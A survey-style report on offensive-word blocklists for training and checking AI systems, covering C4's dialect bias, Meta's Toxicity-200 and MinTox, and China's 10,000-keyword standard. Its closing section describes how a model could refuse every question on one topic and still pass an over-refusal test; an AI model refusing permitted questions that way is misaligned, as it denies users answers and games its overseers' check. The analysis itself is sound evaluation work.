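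| Category assigned by the model | Share of pages the list removed | Share of C4 after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The filter was nearly seven times as likely to remove pages in the AAE category as pages in the White-aligned one. AAE pages made up only about 0.1% of the corpus before filtering.

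These rates are only as accurate as the model's labels, and a model trained on tweets may misjudge web pages. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Data Caricatures*. Using the same model, they counted 447,032 AAE pages without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a fall of 37%, fairly close to the original 42%. They then asked three native AAE speakers trained in linguistics to judge 1,054 of the texts.

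The speakers often disagreed with the model's labels. They found features of AAE in 44.7% of the texts that the model had given a 50% to 60% probability of being AAE, but in only 23.0% of those it had given a probability of 90% or more. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% is therefore the removal rate for pages that the model classified as AAE, and perhaps fewer than half of those contained any. The rate for genuine AAE could be higher or lower.

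Deas and colleagues also tested for the effect using grammar, which relies less on names and vocabulary. They used a different program to look for 17 constructions, such as the habitual "be" in "He be driving" and the missing "is" in "He at home". Every construction was less frequent after filtering, and the missing "is", which had been the most common, became far less so. This check is not fully independent, because it covered only pages that the tweet-trained model had rated at least 30% likely to contain AAE. Still, the effect is hard to dismiss as an artefact of rappers' names. The evidence supports the direction of the bias well, but not its exact size.

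Dialect also overlaps with genre in this data. Before filtering, nearly 15% of the AAE-labelled pages shared long sequences of words with hip-hop lyrics. Lyrics probably contain more of the listed words than everyday AAE does, so some of the removal may be due to lyrics rather than dialect. The removal would still be a problem for a developer who wanted the model to understand either one.

### What a model trained on the remaining text can lose

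A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text, so it learns little about what a rare construction means or what usually follows it. The same is true of topics, so a model trained on few frank pages about sexual health has less to draw on when someone asks about it.

Dodge and colleagues infer that models trained on such data will perform poorly on text from and about minorities. They measured which pages the filter removed, but they did not train models with and without those pages to compare them on AAE.

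They did observe that T5's English vocabulary of word pieces has no single piece for "sex", because the T5 team derived the vocabulary from the filtered text. The software splits the word into "s" and "ex", so the model has to learn the concept from two fragments that mostly mean other things.

Researchers at the AI company Cohere came closest to running the missing experiment. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) trained two small models with the same settings, one on unfiltered text and one on text left after removing every page with a blocklisted word. They tested both on LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage.

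| Training text | Accuracy, all passages | Accuracy, passages without listed words |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 48.97% | 48.89% |
| Word-filtered | 46.15% | 46.17% |

The filtered model was nearly three points worse, and the gap hardly changed when the team excluded the passages containing listed words. Its weaker performance was therefore not limited to predicting swear words.

This is decent evidence that a one-word rule can reduce a model's general ability, but it doesn't settle the question about dialect. Ngo and colleagues used a different list from LDNOOBW and had edited it so that it didn't block words for identities. Their "unfiltered" text also included C4, whose standard version is already filtered with LDNOOBW, so the comparison may understate the loss. Their models had 128 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards.

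Other filters may exclude more slang than word lists do. *SLAyiNG* (2025) examined how well a 1-billion-parameter model predicted examples of queer slang. The model's success was related to the quality scores that the training corpus's filters gave the examples, but not significantly to their toxicity scores. This is only a correlation, but it raises the possibility that quality filters exclude more slang than hate filters do.

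### The case for filtering by word anyway

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build training corpora from the web. Developers have reasons to ignore that advice, the most obvious being that blocklists take little computation. A program can search hundreds of millions of pages for 403 strings without running a language model on any of them. Even Zhou, whose ToxicTrig is meant to replace LDNOOBW, concedes that word lists are convenient for analysing trillions of tokens.

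The better argument for using LDNOOBW is that outsiders could audit C4, because the list was public and the rule fitted into one sentence. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers do not release their filtering programs. In some recent reports, developers say little more than that they removed harmful content. A secret classifier might make better decisions than LDNOOBW, but nobody outside the company can find out whose pages it deletes.

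The list also removes a lot of pornography, which is closer to what Shutterstock designed it for. If the audit's 31% holds for all the removed pages, about 9 million of them were in largely sexual groups. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran LDNOOBW on web pages from August 2024, the five most frequent matches were all sexual or anatomical words. But neither team measured how much pornography got through, so the filter's recall is unknown.

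Filtering out pornography also removes mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier identified the people named in their sample and flagged each sentence that contained a listed word. This flagged 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men, compared with 3.0% and 1.6% for women and men of post-colonial origin. Among Western women, the tested filters removed pornographic actors more often than any other occupation. Many developers would accept that loss, but it slightly reduces women's share of the text, and the sample already had nearly four mentions of men for each mention of a woman. C4's rule deletes the whole page instead of a sentence, so it would remove more mentions of everyone.

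The list is much less useful as a defence against hate. Deas and colleagues found that it reduced the share of AAE texts that their annotators considered stereotyping or unfit for a model to produce, but the annotators still judged 24.5% of the surviving texts to be stereotyping and 28.9% to be unfit. These judgements are not very reliable, because the annotators agreed with one another little more than chance would predict.

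### Scoring pages by what they would lead to

Ngo and colleagues proposed a filter that uses a language model's own expectations. Researchers first write "trigger phrases", short statements of the views they want to exclude, such as a typical white-supremacist complaint. The program takes the beginning of each document, appends a trigger phrase and has a language model calculate how probable the phrase is as a continuation. A racist tirade makes the phrase fairly probable, while a recipe makes it very improbable. The program repeats this for each phrase and removes the document if its highest score exceeds a threshold:

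remove document *d* if max over *t* of log P(*t* | *d*) > −4.0

Here *t* stands for a trigger phrase. The method can catch a hateful page that contains no slur, and it removed 3.7% of the data. The Perspective classifier rated the output of models trained on text filtered this way as less toxic than the output of models trained on unfiltered text or text filtered only by words.

Eleven employees labelled a sample of the documents and found that 9.4% of those proposed for removal were harmful, against 0.7% of those proposed for keeping. The score does find hate, then, but more than 80% of the proposed removals were benign. Another 5.9% of the proposed removals explained a sensitive subject or argued against hateful views, which are the pages a developer would least like to lose. Phrases about politics worked better than phrases about sexism or homophobia.

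The team still used a word list first, to remove explicit material and racial slurs, and recommended combining a narrower list with the new score. Calculating the score also requires a fairly large model. The models they tried with 128 million and 355 million parameters did not reliably find the relevant text.

Keeping only well-written pages is not an adequate substitute. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested a classifier that prefers pages resembling Wikipedia. It removed about 15% of the sentences in their sample but kept more than 90% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. Classifiers can also be biased against dialects. In tests by Deas and colleagues, 13 of 16 automated filters were more likely to remove African American English than White mainstream English.

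### Word counts as one signal among many

A simpler improvement is to count the listed words on each page and decide later whether to remove it. *RedPajama* (2024) describes an open collection of web text with dozens of measurements for each page, including its length, the proportion of repeated phrases and the number of matches with LDNOOBW. A developer can tolerate one match in a long article, or act on matches only when other measurements also look bad.

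A published match count can still be used as an all-or-nothing filter. *Suri* (2024), a project on following long writing instructions, took its texts from this collection and excluded any with a match, which recreates C4's rule.

Dividing the number of blocklisted words on a page by the page's length removes the penalty on long documents. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first model for mobile phones, does this with the German and English versions of LDNOOBW, removing a text only if its proportion of profane words exceeds a threshold. An encyclopedia article can then quote a swear word and stay in the data, though a short post containing one may still be removed.

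For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection computed about 40 signals for each web page, including a count of blocked terms in the page's language. To choose filtering rules, its developers had a language model grade a sample of pages for quality and used a program to search for rules that would remove poor pages while losing little text. Before adopting a rule, they read examples of what it would remove and keep. They also tested their quality classifier on well-written pages about taboo subjects, which filters tend to delete when a single blocked word is enough to remove a page.

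Another of their results shows why such checks are needed. A widely copied set of rules about features such as document length and repetition would have removed 80–88% of the text in their curated web collections on mathematics, code and science. Developers had inherited these rules much as they had inherited LDNOOBW, although the rules are not a blocklist.

### What recent open corpora do

Several recent projects search for banned words in a page's web address rather than its text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removing pages whose addresses contain banned words or parts of words, before any filtering of the text. If the address contains none of these terms, the rule doesn't remove the page, whether it is a medical article that mentions sex or a hateful post on an ordinary forum.

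*FLUX* (2026) checks page addresses somewhat more cautiously, using three lists of bad words. An entry on the strict list counts only when hyphens or full stops separate it from the surrounding text, which avoids the Scunthorpe problem. An entry on the second list counts anywhere in the address, and a page fails the third only if its address contains at least two entries from that list. In one reported run, the strict list removed 343 documents, containing about 0.01% of the text.

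Other developers rely on classifiers. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese corpus of 372 million documents and another 2.9 million that the team separated out because they had high toxicity scores. The team published these as a separate subset, so other researchers can check what the classifier excluded without rebuilding the corpus, as the C4 auditors had to do.

The one-word rule is still used. *Fietje* (2024) describes a Dutch model whose developers excluded every document containing any word on their list, including *zak*, which is an insult but also the ordinary word for a bag. They acknowledged the ambiguity and planned to add other measures later. Because they were further training an existing model, they could discard more text than someone training a model from scratch.

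Keyword filters have also spread to subjects other than offensive language. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a filter meant to remove writing about AI systems that turn against people. The researchers aimed for a list that would catch all 230 examples they had labelled while removing less than 10% of the training data. Setting both targets in advance is good practice, but a list that catches every example used to build it may still miss others.

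### A longer successor

Shutterstock no longer maintains its list. An extended version on the AI platform Hugging Face, *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, combines it with many other lists from the web. The extended version has more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, and its author says native speakers still need to review them.

Coverage is uneven across languages. The English file has 12,996 entries and the Polish one 12,639, while German has 685 and Zulu 115. Six languages account for almost two thirds of all entries. Klingon, invented for *Star Trek*, has 33, nearly twice as many as Cebuano, which millions of people in the Philippines speak. Variants of the same words inflate the largest files. The author attributes the length of the English file partly to alternative spellings and that of the Polish file to grammatical forms.

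The author put 51 doubtful words in a separate file, with labels for medical, legal, religious and other uses, so a developer who loads only the main files will not block them. The files for other languages omit any word that is already in the English file, so someone filtering German text needs both the German and English files to catch the English swear words that Germans use.

The author recommends using the lists as an additional quality criterion, as RedPajama does, or to help train a classifier. Under C4's rule, a much longer list would do more harm, because any one of its unreviewed entries could delete a whole page.

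## Toxicity-200: Meta's word lists for 200 languages

Toxicity-200 is a set of word lists in 200 languages that Meta published in 2022 to catch translations containing an offensive word with no counterpart in the source. Meta made the lists for No Language Left Behind, a project to build a single model that could translate between all of those languages. In testing, the model mistranslated a word in a Northern Kurdish sentence about a dinosaur's claw, and the English version was about a penis. A Wolof sentence about biological clocks became a remark about "self-absorbed idiots", an insult that apparently didn't come from any word in the source.

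The project team calls this error added toxicity. If the source contains a slur, a translation that also contains one may be accurate, and the team wanted the model to stay faithful to its source. A program therefore searches both texts and reports a problem only if it finds an entry from the word lists in the translation and none in the source.

This comparison avoids many of the mistakes an ordinary blocklist would make. An article about anatomy, for example, will often match the lists in both languages, so the program does not flag it. The team warned against assuming that the lists would be suitable for moderating content or suppressing offensive machine-generated text.

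### One English list and its translations

Meta's team began with an English list and paid professional translators to put it into the other languages, whereas HurtLex's translations came from a multilingual dictionary, with poor results. Meta's translators received a form that gave each entry's category, part of speech and level of formality, and pointed to dictionary definitions of the offensive sense. The form included a suggestion to replace any translation that also had an innocent meaning with a more clearly offensive phrase of up to three words.

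Translators could add about 40 local terms that had no direct English equivalent, with an explanation of each. They could enter as many inflections as they needed, but the team asked them to leave out rare and archaic ones. Variant spellings were optional. The form had space for a second translator to review the list and suggest changes. The team later introduced a one-hour training session and periodically ran the lists on varied texts to find ambiguous entries.

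The finished lists have an average of 271 entries and a median of 143. The shortest has 36 entries and the longest 6,078. A few very long lists, mostly in languages with many word endings, pull up the average. The Czech list has 2,534 entries and the Polish list 2,004, because an insult in either language can take a different ending for each grammatical case, and the lists' matching program needs an entry for each form.

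The lists started from English, mostly American English, which also affects which insults they cover. The team considered ethnic and racial slurs perhaps the hardest terms to translate, since a slur for an American minority may have no equivalent elsewhere. Translators also had only about 40 places for all of a country's own ethnic, religious and regional insults. The team found no good solution, because unlimited additions filled the lists with noise and limited ones frustrated the translators.

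Some translators supplied a translation for every English entry even when no real equivalent existed, so the team asked them to decide first whether an entry had an equivalent. The team could do less about the shortage of translators for smaller languages, where one person's view of what is offensive may determine most of the list.

### The word-boundary problem

The matching program, later named ETOX, converts text to lower case and matches whole words, which avoids the Scunthorpe problem in languages that separate words with spaces.

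Chinese, Burmese and a few other languages don't put spaces between words. For these, ETOX first runs both the text and the list through SentencePiece, a program that divides text into frequently occurring pieces. These pieces need not be words, so ETOX can flag harmless text. For example, if SentencePiece split the English word "assigned" into "ass" and "igned", ETOX would report an insult. ETOX can also miss a real insult if SentencePiece has joined it to a neighbouring character.

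ETOX also handled Hindi and Bengali badly, even though both languages put spaces between words. One likely reason is that common programming tools don't treat the vowel signs of Indian scripts as letters, so they split words in the middle.

The problem was serious enough that the main audit of the lists excluded 27 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Thai. More than a billion people speak at least one of them. Even a well-chosen list in one of these languages may be useless until someone fixes the software that searches for its entries.

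### Translating 472,991 sentences about people

*Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) reports the audit. The researchers needed source sentences that contained no listed words but were likely to produce offensive translations. They used HolisticBias, a collection of 472,991 English sentences made by filling templates with nouns and nearly 600 descriptions of people. Typical examples are "I am a disabled parent." and "What do you think about disabled parents?"

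They used a No Language Left Behind model with 3.3 billion parameters to translate every sentence into 164 languages. Besides the 27 languages with word-boundary problems, they dropped seven for technical reasons, such as untranslated English in the output. They also dropped Pangasinan and Igbo because the lists for those two languages contained too many ambiguous words.

ETOX flagged between 0% and 5% of the translations, depending on the language, and less than 1% in all but 13 languages. These rates depend on the word lists as well as the model. The researchers had treated rates above 5% as a sign of a faulty list and removed those languages, so the 5% maximum is partly their own choice. A language's rate had no clear relationship with the quality of its translations.

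Among the descriptions, invented words such as "blicket" produced the highest rate of flags, 3.0%, probably because the model had little basis for translating them. Words for sexual orientation came next, at 1.5%, followed by gender and sex at 0.7% and disability and other "ability" terms at 0.4%. In Spanish and Catalan, the model sometimes translated "queer" as a homophobic slur. Someone using the system to introduce themselves could appear to be using a slur, and might not know enough of the other language to notice.

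### What the human check measured

For eight of the target languages, a native-speaking linguist read every flagged translation and decided whether the listed word was offensive in that sentence.

| Target language | Flags | Wrong flags | Wrong, as a share of flags | Wrong, as a share of all translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 158 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| French | 898 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.0002% |
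| Basque | 4,802 | 45 | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 313 | 5.9% | 0.07% |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 427 | 35.8% | 0.09% |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 49 | 29 | 59.2% | 0.006% |
| Chinese (Traditional) | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |

Costa-jussà and colleagues call the fourth column the "FP rate", but it is the share of flags that were wrong, or one minus precision. The last column, calculated from their counts, is close to a true false-positive rate because nearly all of the translations were acceptable. The two measures rank the languages differently. Simplified Chinese has by far the worst precision, 41%, but ETOX wrongly flagged only 29 of almost 473,000 Chinese translations. In Kinyarwanda, it wrongly flagged more than ten times as many, yet its precision was 94%.

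The researchers also looked for missed words in 255 to 280 unflagged translations per language, drawn from the kinds of sentence most likely to go wrong. But they told the annotators to count only other forms of words already on the list, such as a missing plural, and to ignore anything else they found offensive. By this test, ETOX missed eight of 276 French sentences, seven of 279 Basque ones and two of 280 in Traditional Chinese. It missed none in the other five languages.

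This is a useful check on whether the lists contain enough inflected forms, but it doesn't measure recall. An insult that no translator had thought of would count as a correct pass. The denominator is also wrong for recall, since it is the number of unflagged sentences instead of offensive ones.

A small error rate among unflagged texts can mean very poor recall. If the narrow French result of 2.9% held for all 472,093 unflagged French translations, ETOX would have missed about 13,700 offensive ones and caught 897, a recall of about 6%. The true number of missing inflections is probably much lower, because the sample was weighted towards risky sentences.

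Before the audit, the No Language Left Behind team had come closer to measuring recall by running the lists on Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. About 14% of the comments were toxic. To test the other languages, the team translated the comments with its own model and averaged the results over the languages it translated well enough.

| Test on labelled comments | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
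|---|---|---|---|
| English, one or more entries | 71.4% | 62.8% | 6.6% |
| English, two or more entries | 19.7% | 88.1% | 0.4% |
| Average of other languages, one or more entries | 22.8% | 56.0% | 2.6% |

The English list caught most of the toxic comments, while the average translated list caught fewer than a quarter. Part of that gap may come from the translation model, which could have softened or dropped insults before the text reached ETOX.

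Precision also depended heavily on the source sentences. The auditors repeated their check on translations of FLORES, a test set of formal sentences from Wikimedia sites. Across the same eight languages, 32 of ETOX's 37 flags were wrong, giving a combined precision of 14%, compared with 94% on HolisticBias. The lists and the translation model were the same both times, but real insults were much rarer in the FLORES translations.

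### MinTox: ban the word and translate again

One way to reduce added toxicity is to clean the model's training data, which consists of sentences paired with their translations. C4's developers had deleted every page with a listed word. Meta's researchers preferred to remove pairs in which the two sides contained different numbers of entries from the word lists, so that the model could still learn to translate offensive language.

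When the auditors trained a small English–Spanish model without any such mismatched pairs, ETOX's flags fell from 2,320 to 247 and translation quality hardly changed. A looser rule, which removed only pairs that differed by more than one entry, cut the Spanish flags by about half but increased the Basque ones from 1,167 to 1,373.

Cleaning the data means training the model again, which is slow and expensive. MinTox, a method from Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023), in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, works on a finished model:

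1. The model translates the sentence as usual.
2. ETOX searches the translation. If it finds no entry, the user gets that translation.
3. If it finds one, ETOX searches the source. If the source also contains an entry, the translation stands.
4. If the source contains none, the program bans the word it found, including versions with different capitalisation.
5. The model translates the sentence again and the user gets the new version.

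The ban applies during beam search, in which the model develops several possible translations at once (here, five) and keeps the most probable. At each step, the program discards any candidate that would complete the banned word. Most sentences never reach this stage, so the method adds little computation.

The researchers compared MinTox with ReSeTOX using a No Language Left Behind model with 600 million parameters. ReSeTOX is an earlier method that adjusts the model's attention weights when it detects an offensive word. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human translator's, on a scale from 0 to 100.

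| Method | Flagged, FLORES | BLEU, FLORES | Flagged, HolisticBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.592% | 17.96 | 0.407% |
| ReSeTOX | 0.585% | 16.59 | 0.232% |
| MinTox | 0.033% | 17.29 | 0.030% |

MinTox removed about 94% of the flags on FLORES but lowered BLEU by 0.67 points, a surprisingly large drop for a method that should have changed fewer than one translation in a hundred. With another Meta model, the speech-to-text translator SeamlessM4T, BLEU fell only from 22.31 to 22.28 on translations out of English.

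The 94% is less impressive than it looks because MinTox bans the words that ETOX counts. The auditors' check of eight languages suggests that many of the original FLORES flags were wrong. In those cases, MinTox may have forced the model to replace a correct word with a worse one.

The researchers also tried banning the whole list whenever ETOX found an added entry. In speech translation out of English, this reduced the flagged share from 0.176% to 0.080% compared with banning only the detected word, but BLEU fell from 24.92 to 23.89. They decided the gain did not justify the extra computation and banned only the detected word in the remaining tests.

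### How a banned word returns

Native speakers of Catalan and Spanish then read the SeamlessM4T translations that ETOX had originally flagged, which provides better evidence than the automatic count. MinTox reduced the number of truly offensive translations containing a listed word from 231 to 21 in Catalan and from 826 to 59 in Spanish.

Of the 21 Catalan failures, 18 involved the word *porqueria* (filth or rubbish). In 17 of these, the program had banned *porqueria* and the model wrote it anyway. In the other, the model used it to replace a different banned word.

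A banned word can still appear because the model can often build the same word from different tokens. MinTox converted *porqueria* into one sequence, *por* + *quer* + *ia*, and banned only that sequence. The model could still write *por* + *qu* + *eria*, which produces the same text. The ban didn't make the word any less probable in the context, so the model was quite likely to produce it from other tokens.

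Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest banning every possible division of the word. Repeating the check on the second translation would also help. MinTox as tested doesn't do this, so it misses cases in which the model has replaced one listed word with another.

Neither change would catch insults that aren't on the list. After MinTox ran, the Spanish reader found 17 offensive translations that ETOX now passed. In 16 of them, the model had used *burro*, "donkey", as an insult. In a Russian example, the model replaced a banned sexist insult with the same noun in another grammatical case, a form the list's builders had left out.

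Even a successful ban doesn't guarantee a correct translation. SeamlessM4T called a "plump father" stupid in Catalan, but with that word banned, it correctly called him *robust*. It translated "hearing-impaired girl" as a vulgar insult, and with the insult banned, it produced a meaningless phrase about a girl "of the herring". The second version is less hurtful, but the reader still doesn't learn that the girl has trouble hearing.

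MinTox also works less well when the output is speech. On FLEURS, a spoken version of FLORES, it removed 83% of the flags from text translated out of English but only about a quarter from speech. MinTox bans words in an intermediate text but not in the later stages that turn this text into sound. The researchers also had to transcribe the speech automatically before ETOX could check it, which adds errors.

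Meta soon included this kind of safeguard in its research releases. *Seamless* (Barrault, Chung and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of speech translation models that Meta released that November with a system for detecting and reducing added toxicity.

### From word lists to trained detectors

ETOX's weakness is that it detects only listed words. Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *MuTox*, trained a classifier to replace it. Annotators labelled 20,000 short recordings each in English and Spanish and about 4,000 in each of 28 other languages. An existing model converts speech or text into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, and MuTox is a small network trained to recognise which strings go with offensive speech. Because similar meanings get similar numbers across languages, MuTox can also score languages for which it has no labelled examples.

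The researchers transcribed the recordings automatically and ran both MuTox and ETOX on the text. They set MuTox's threshold so that its precision was at least 30% in most languages, or equal to ETOX's if that was higher. They then compared the two systems' recall.

| Language | ETOX precision | ETOX recall | MuTox recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40% | 31% | 67% |
| Polish | 12% | 88% | 79% |
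| Hindi | 6% | 1% | 79% |
| Urdu | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Mandarin | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Average of 30 languages | 17% | 35% | 58% |

The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.19 to 0.38. ETOX caught none of the 140 offensive Mandarin recordings in the test set and almost none of the Hindi ones, probably in large part because it can't find word boundaries. In Polish, it caught more than MuTox, but 88% of its flags were wrong.

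These figures don't describe ordinary speech, because the researchers used ETOX to choose many of the recordings. The collection therefore contains unusually many listed words, including harmless uses of them, which would lower ETOX's precision. The selection may also have raised its recall, because offensive recordings without a listed word were less likely to be chosen.

ETOX caught more than 80% of profanity but did poorly on hate speech and on threats and bullying. The researchers found that the English entries "stupid" and "fool" produced many wrong flags. Slur matches were usually correct, but slurs made up little of the offensive speech. Removing the mild insults would therefore make the English list more precise without making it much better at catching hate.

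By March 2026, Meta's researchers had OmniTOX, a successor to MuTox for many more languages. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents translation models for more than 1,600 languages and uses OmniTOX to check them. These are research models, and Meta's consumer products may use something else.

Across 30 languages, OmniTOX has a mean AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for MuTox. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen offensive sentence higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Nobody has tested OmniTOX on the other 1,570 or so languages, for lack of labelled sentences.

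To measure added toxicity, Alastruey and colleagues compare OmniTOX's scores for the source and the translation. They first subtract each language's average score on harmless sentences, so that a language doesn't look toxic just because the detector tends to score it high. They then flag a translation if its score exceeds the source's by more than a threshold and its estimated probability of being toxic is above 20%. In tests on 207 languages, they flagged less than 1.5% of the translations from each of four models, two new and two older. The test sentences were deliberately harmless, so these rates may not hold for heated arguments or slang.

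The new detector, OmniTOX, also casts doubt on one of the word lists' findings. In 2022, ETOX flagged 0.80% of translations out of English and 0.27% of translations into English. The project team wondered whether the model really added more insults in other languages or the lists were too sensitive there. When OmniTOX checked a smaller model from the same project, it flagged 0.07% of translations out of English and 1.10% of those into English, reversing the pattern. The test sentences and thresholds were different, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it makes oversensitive lists a more plausible explanation.

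OmniTOX can't simply take ETOX's place in MinTox. It gives each sentence a single score, and MinTox needs to know which word to ban.

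## China's standard of at least 10,000 keywords

The Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025 calls for a "keyword library" of at least 10,000 entries, with minimum numbers for ethnic hatred and several kinds of discrimination. It applies to generative AI services offered to the public and took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security were among its drafters. The Chinese original is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

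TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, had already published the same minimums in February 2024 in a technical document called TC260-003, which CSET translated under the same title (2024). The new version changed the list's status and some of its uses.

| | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of document | committee's technical document | recommended national standard |
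| Keyword minimums | main text, worded as "should" | appendix marked "for reference" |
| Suspending users | after three bad inputs in a row or five in a day | provider sets and announces the limit |
| Output on users' devices | no specific rule | review with keyword libraries or similar technology |

In TC260-003, "should" marks a recommendation, and missing a recommendation did not affect an assessment's overall result. A provider with 9,000 keywords could therefore still report that it fully met the requirements. The 2025 version drops that rule but moves the minimums to an appendix for reference, whose assessment steps don't include counting keywords.

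### Why providers follow a recommended standard

Chinese national standards labelled GB are mandatory, and those labelled GB/T are recommended. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, says a recommended standard becomes mandatory in practice when regulators refer to it in their enforcement measures.

The binding rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. According to the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide to algorithm and model filing, anyone offering the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a safety assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The application goes through the CAC's provincial office to the national one. A company that builds on a model someone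 else has already filed goes through a separate registration process.

By 28 February 2026, 796 services had completed filing and 481 applications had registered, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Its notice for March and April adds 72 services and 49 applications.

The introduction to GB/T 45654-2025 says the standard supports this filing work. *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, lists a blocklist of at least 10,000 terms and a safety report of more than 100 pages among the core filing requirements. A company that wants to launch a chatbot thus has good reason to treat the minimum as binding, regardless of the appendix's label. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* adds that the CAC is more cautious about products that rely on foreign services, which often lack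 controls on prohibited content. CSET doubts that the standard's stricter measures are enforceable while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

### How the 10,000 entries divide up

The standard lists 31 safety risks and sets keyword minimums for 17 of them. Eight fall under violations of "core socialist values": subversion, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism and extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false information, and other illegal content. The other nine cover discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health, plus a category for any other kind.

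| Part of the list | Minimum for each risk | Minimum in total |
|---|---|---|
| Eight risks in the first group | 200 | 1,600 |
| Nine kinds of discrimination | 100 | 900 |
| Left to the provider | none | 7,500 |
| Whole list | | 10,000 |

The category minimums add up to 2,500 keywords, a quarter of the required 10,000. The minimums for hate speech, which covers ethnic hatred and nine kinds of discrimination, add up to 1,100. A provider could list 7,700 keywords about subversion and 100 about gender discrimination and still meet every minimum. Sexual orientation is not a named category, so a provider could also comply without listing any homophobic slurs.

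The standard doesn't define "keyword", so spelling variants of one insult may each count as an entry, and a phrase nobody has used for decades may count too. The keywords also don't have to cover every language the service supports, though the standard's banks of test questions do. Under the standard as written, 10,000 Chinese keywords would be enough for a chatbot that also answers in English.

### One list for hatred and for politics

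Content rules can protect people from abuse, as a ban on ethnic slurs does, or protect the state from criticism, as a ban on harming the national image does. The *Interim Measures* include rules of both kinds in one clause, which bans incitement to subvert the state, separatism and the promotion of ethnic hatred. The next clause requires providers to prevent discrimination. CSET's introduction to its translation of the May 2024 draft lists hate speech and criticism of the Communist Party's monopoly on power among the content the standard was mainly meant to prevent.

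Combining the two purposes makes the list hard to judge from outside. A provider can truthfully say it has 10,000 keywords against harmful content even if most of them are political. The purposes can also conflict. An entry meant to stop separatism might include the name of a region or an ethnic minority, which could block a member of that minority from describing discrimination against them. If the provider records which risk each entry addresses, a reviewer can at least look for such conflicts and measure the two kinds of error separately.

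### Where providers use the keywords

Providers must filter all training data before using it. The standard lists keywords, classifiers and manual spot checks as possible methods, but doesn't specify whether a single keyword match should remove a whole document, as happened in C4. A companion standard on training data took effect on the same day. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*, the companion standard sets its own minimum of 10,000 keywords, which must also help identify intellectual property infringements.

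Assessors then check the filtered data. In one check, they use technical means such as keywords and classifiers to test at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. If a provider had already removed every match with its keyword list, checking with the same list would give a score of 100%, however much the list had missed. In a second check, people read at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% must pass. These readers can notice hateful text that contains no keyword.

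Providers also use keywords, classifiers and other means to examine what users type. They must announce a rule for suspending people who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" information. If a provider counted every match as a violation, false positives could lead it to suspend someone who quoted a slur several times while asking for advice about harassment.

The model's answers go through a similar assessment. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions and check the answers by hand, then repeat the test using keywords, classifiers or other technical means. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. A poor keyword list can make a model look safer than it is, because harmful answers pass a keyword check if they contain no listed keyword.

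Providers of models that run on a phone or another device must review generated content with "technologies such as keyword libraries" and update the library regularly when the device is online. The standard has no equally explicit rule for chatbots that run on a company's servers, although the companies that run them also filter output. A guide from September 2025 recommends maintaining keyword libraries to prepare for security incidents, according to the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted Guide on Generated Artificial Intelligence Service*.

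### The test for refusing too much

The standard does include a check on over-blocking, which many safety rules lack. Each provider needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should answer. At least 20 must deal with each of 13 topics: China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history, and heroes and martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. These minimums account for 260 questions, and the provider chooses the subjects of the rest. Testers draw at least 300 questions at random, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. (A second bank contains questions the model should refuse, and it has to refuse at least 95% of those.)

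The 5% limit applies to the whole sample, so a model can refuse every question on one topic and still pass. Suppose a bank has 500 questions, 20 of them about ethnicity, and a model refuses all 20 but answers everything else. A random draw of 300 will include 12 of the 20 on average, for a refusal rate of 4%. The model fails only if the draw includes 16 or more, which happens about 5% of the time.

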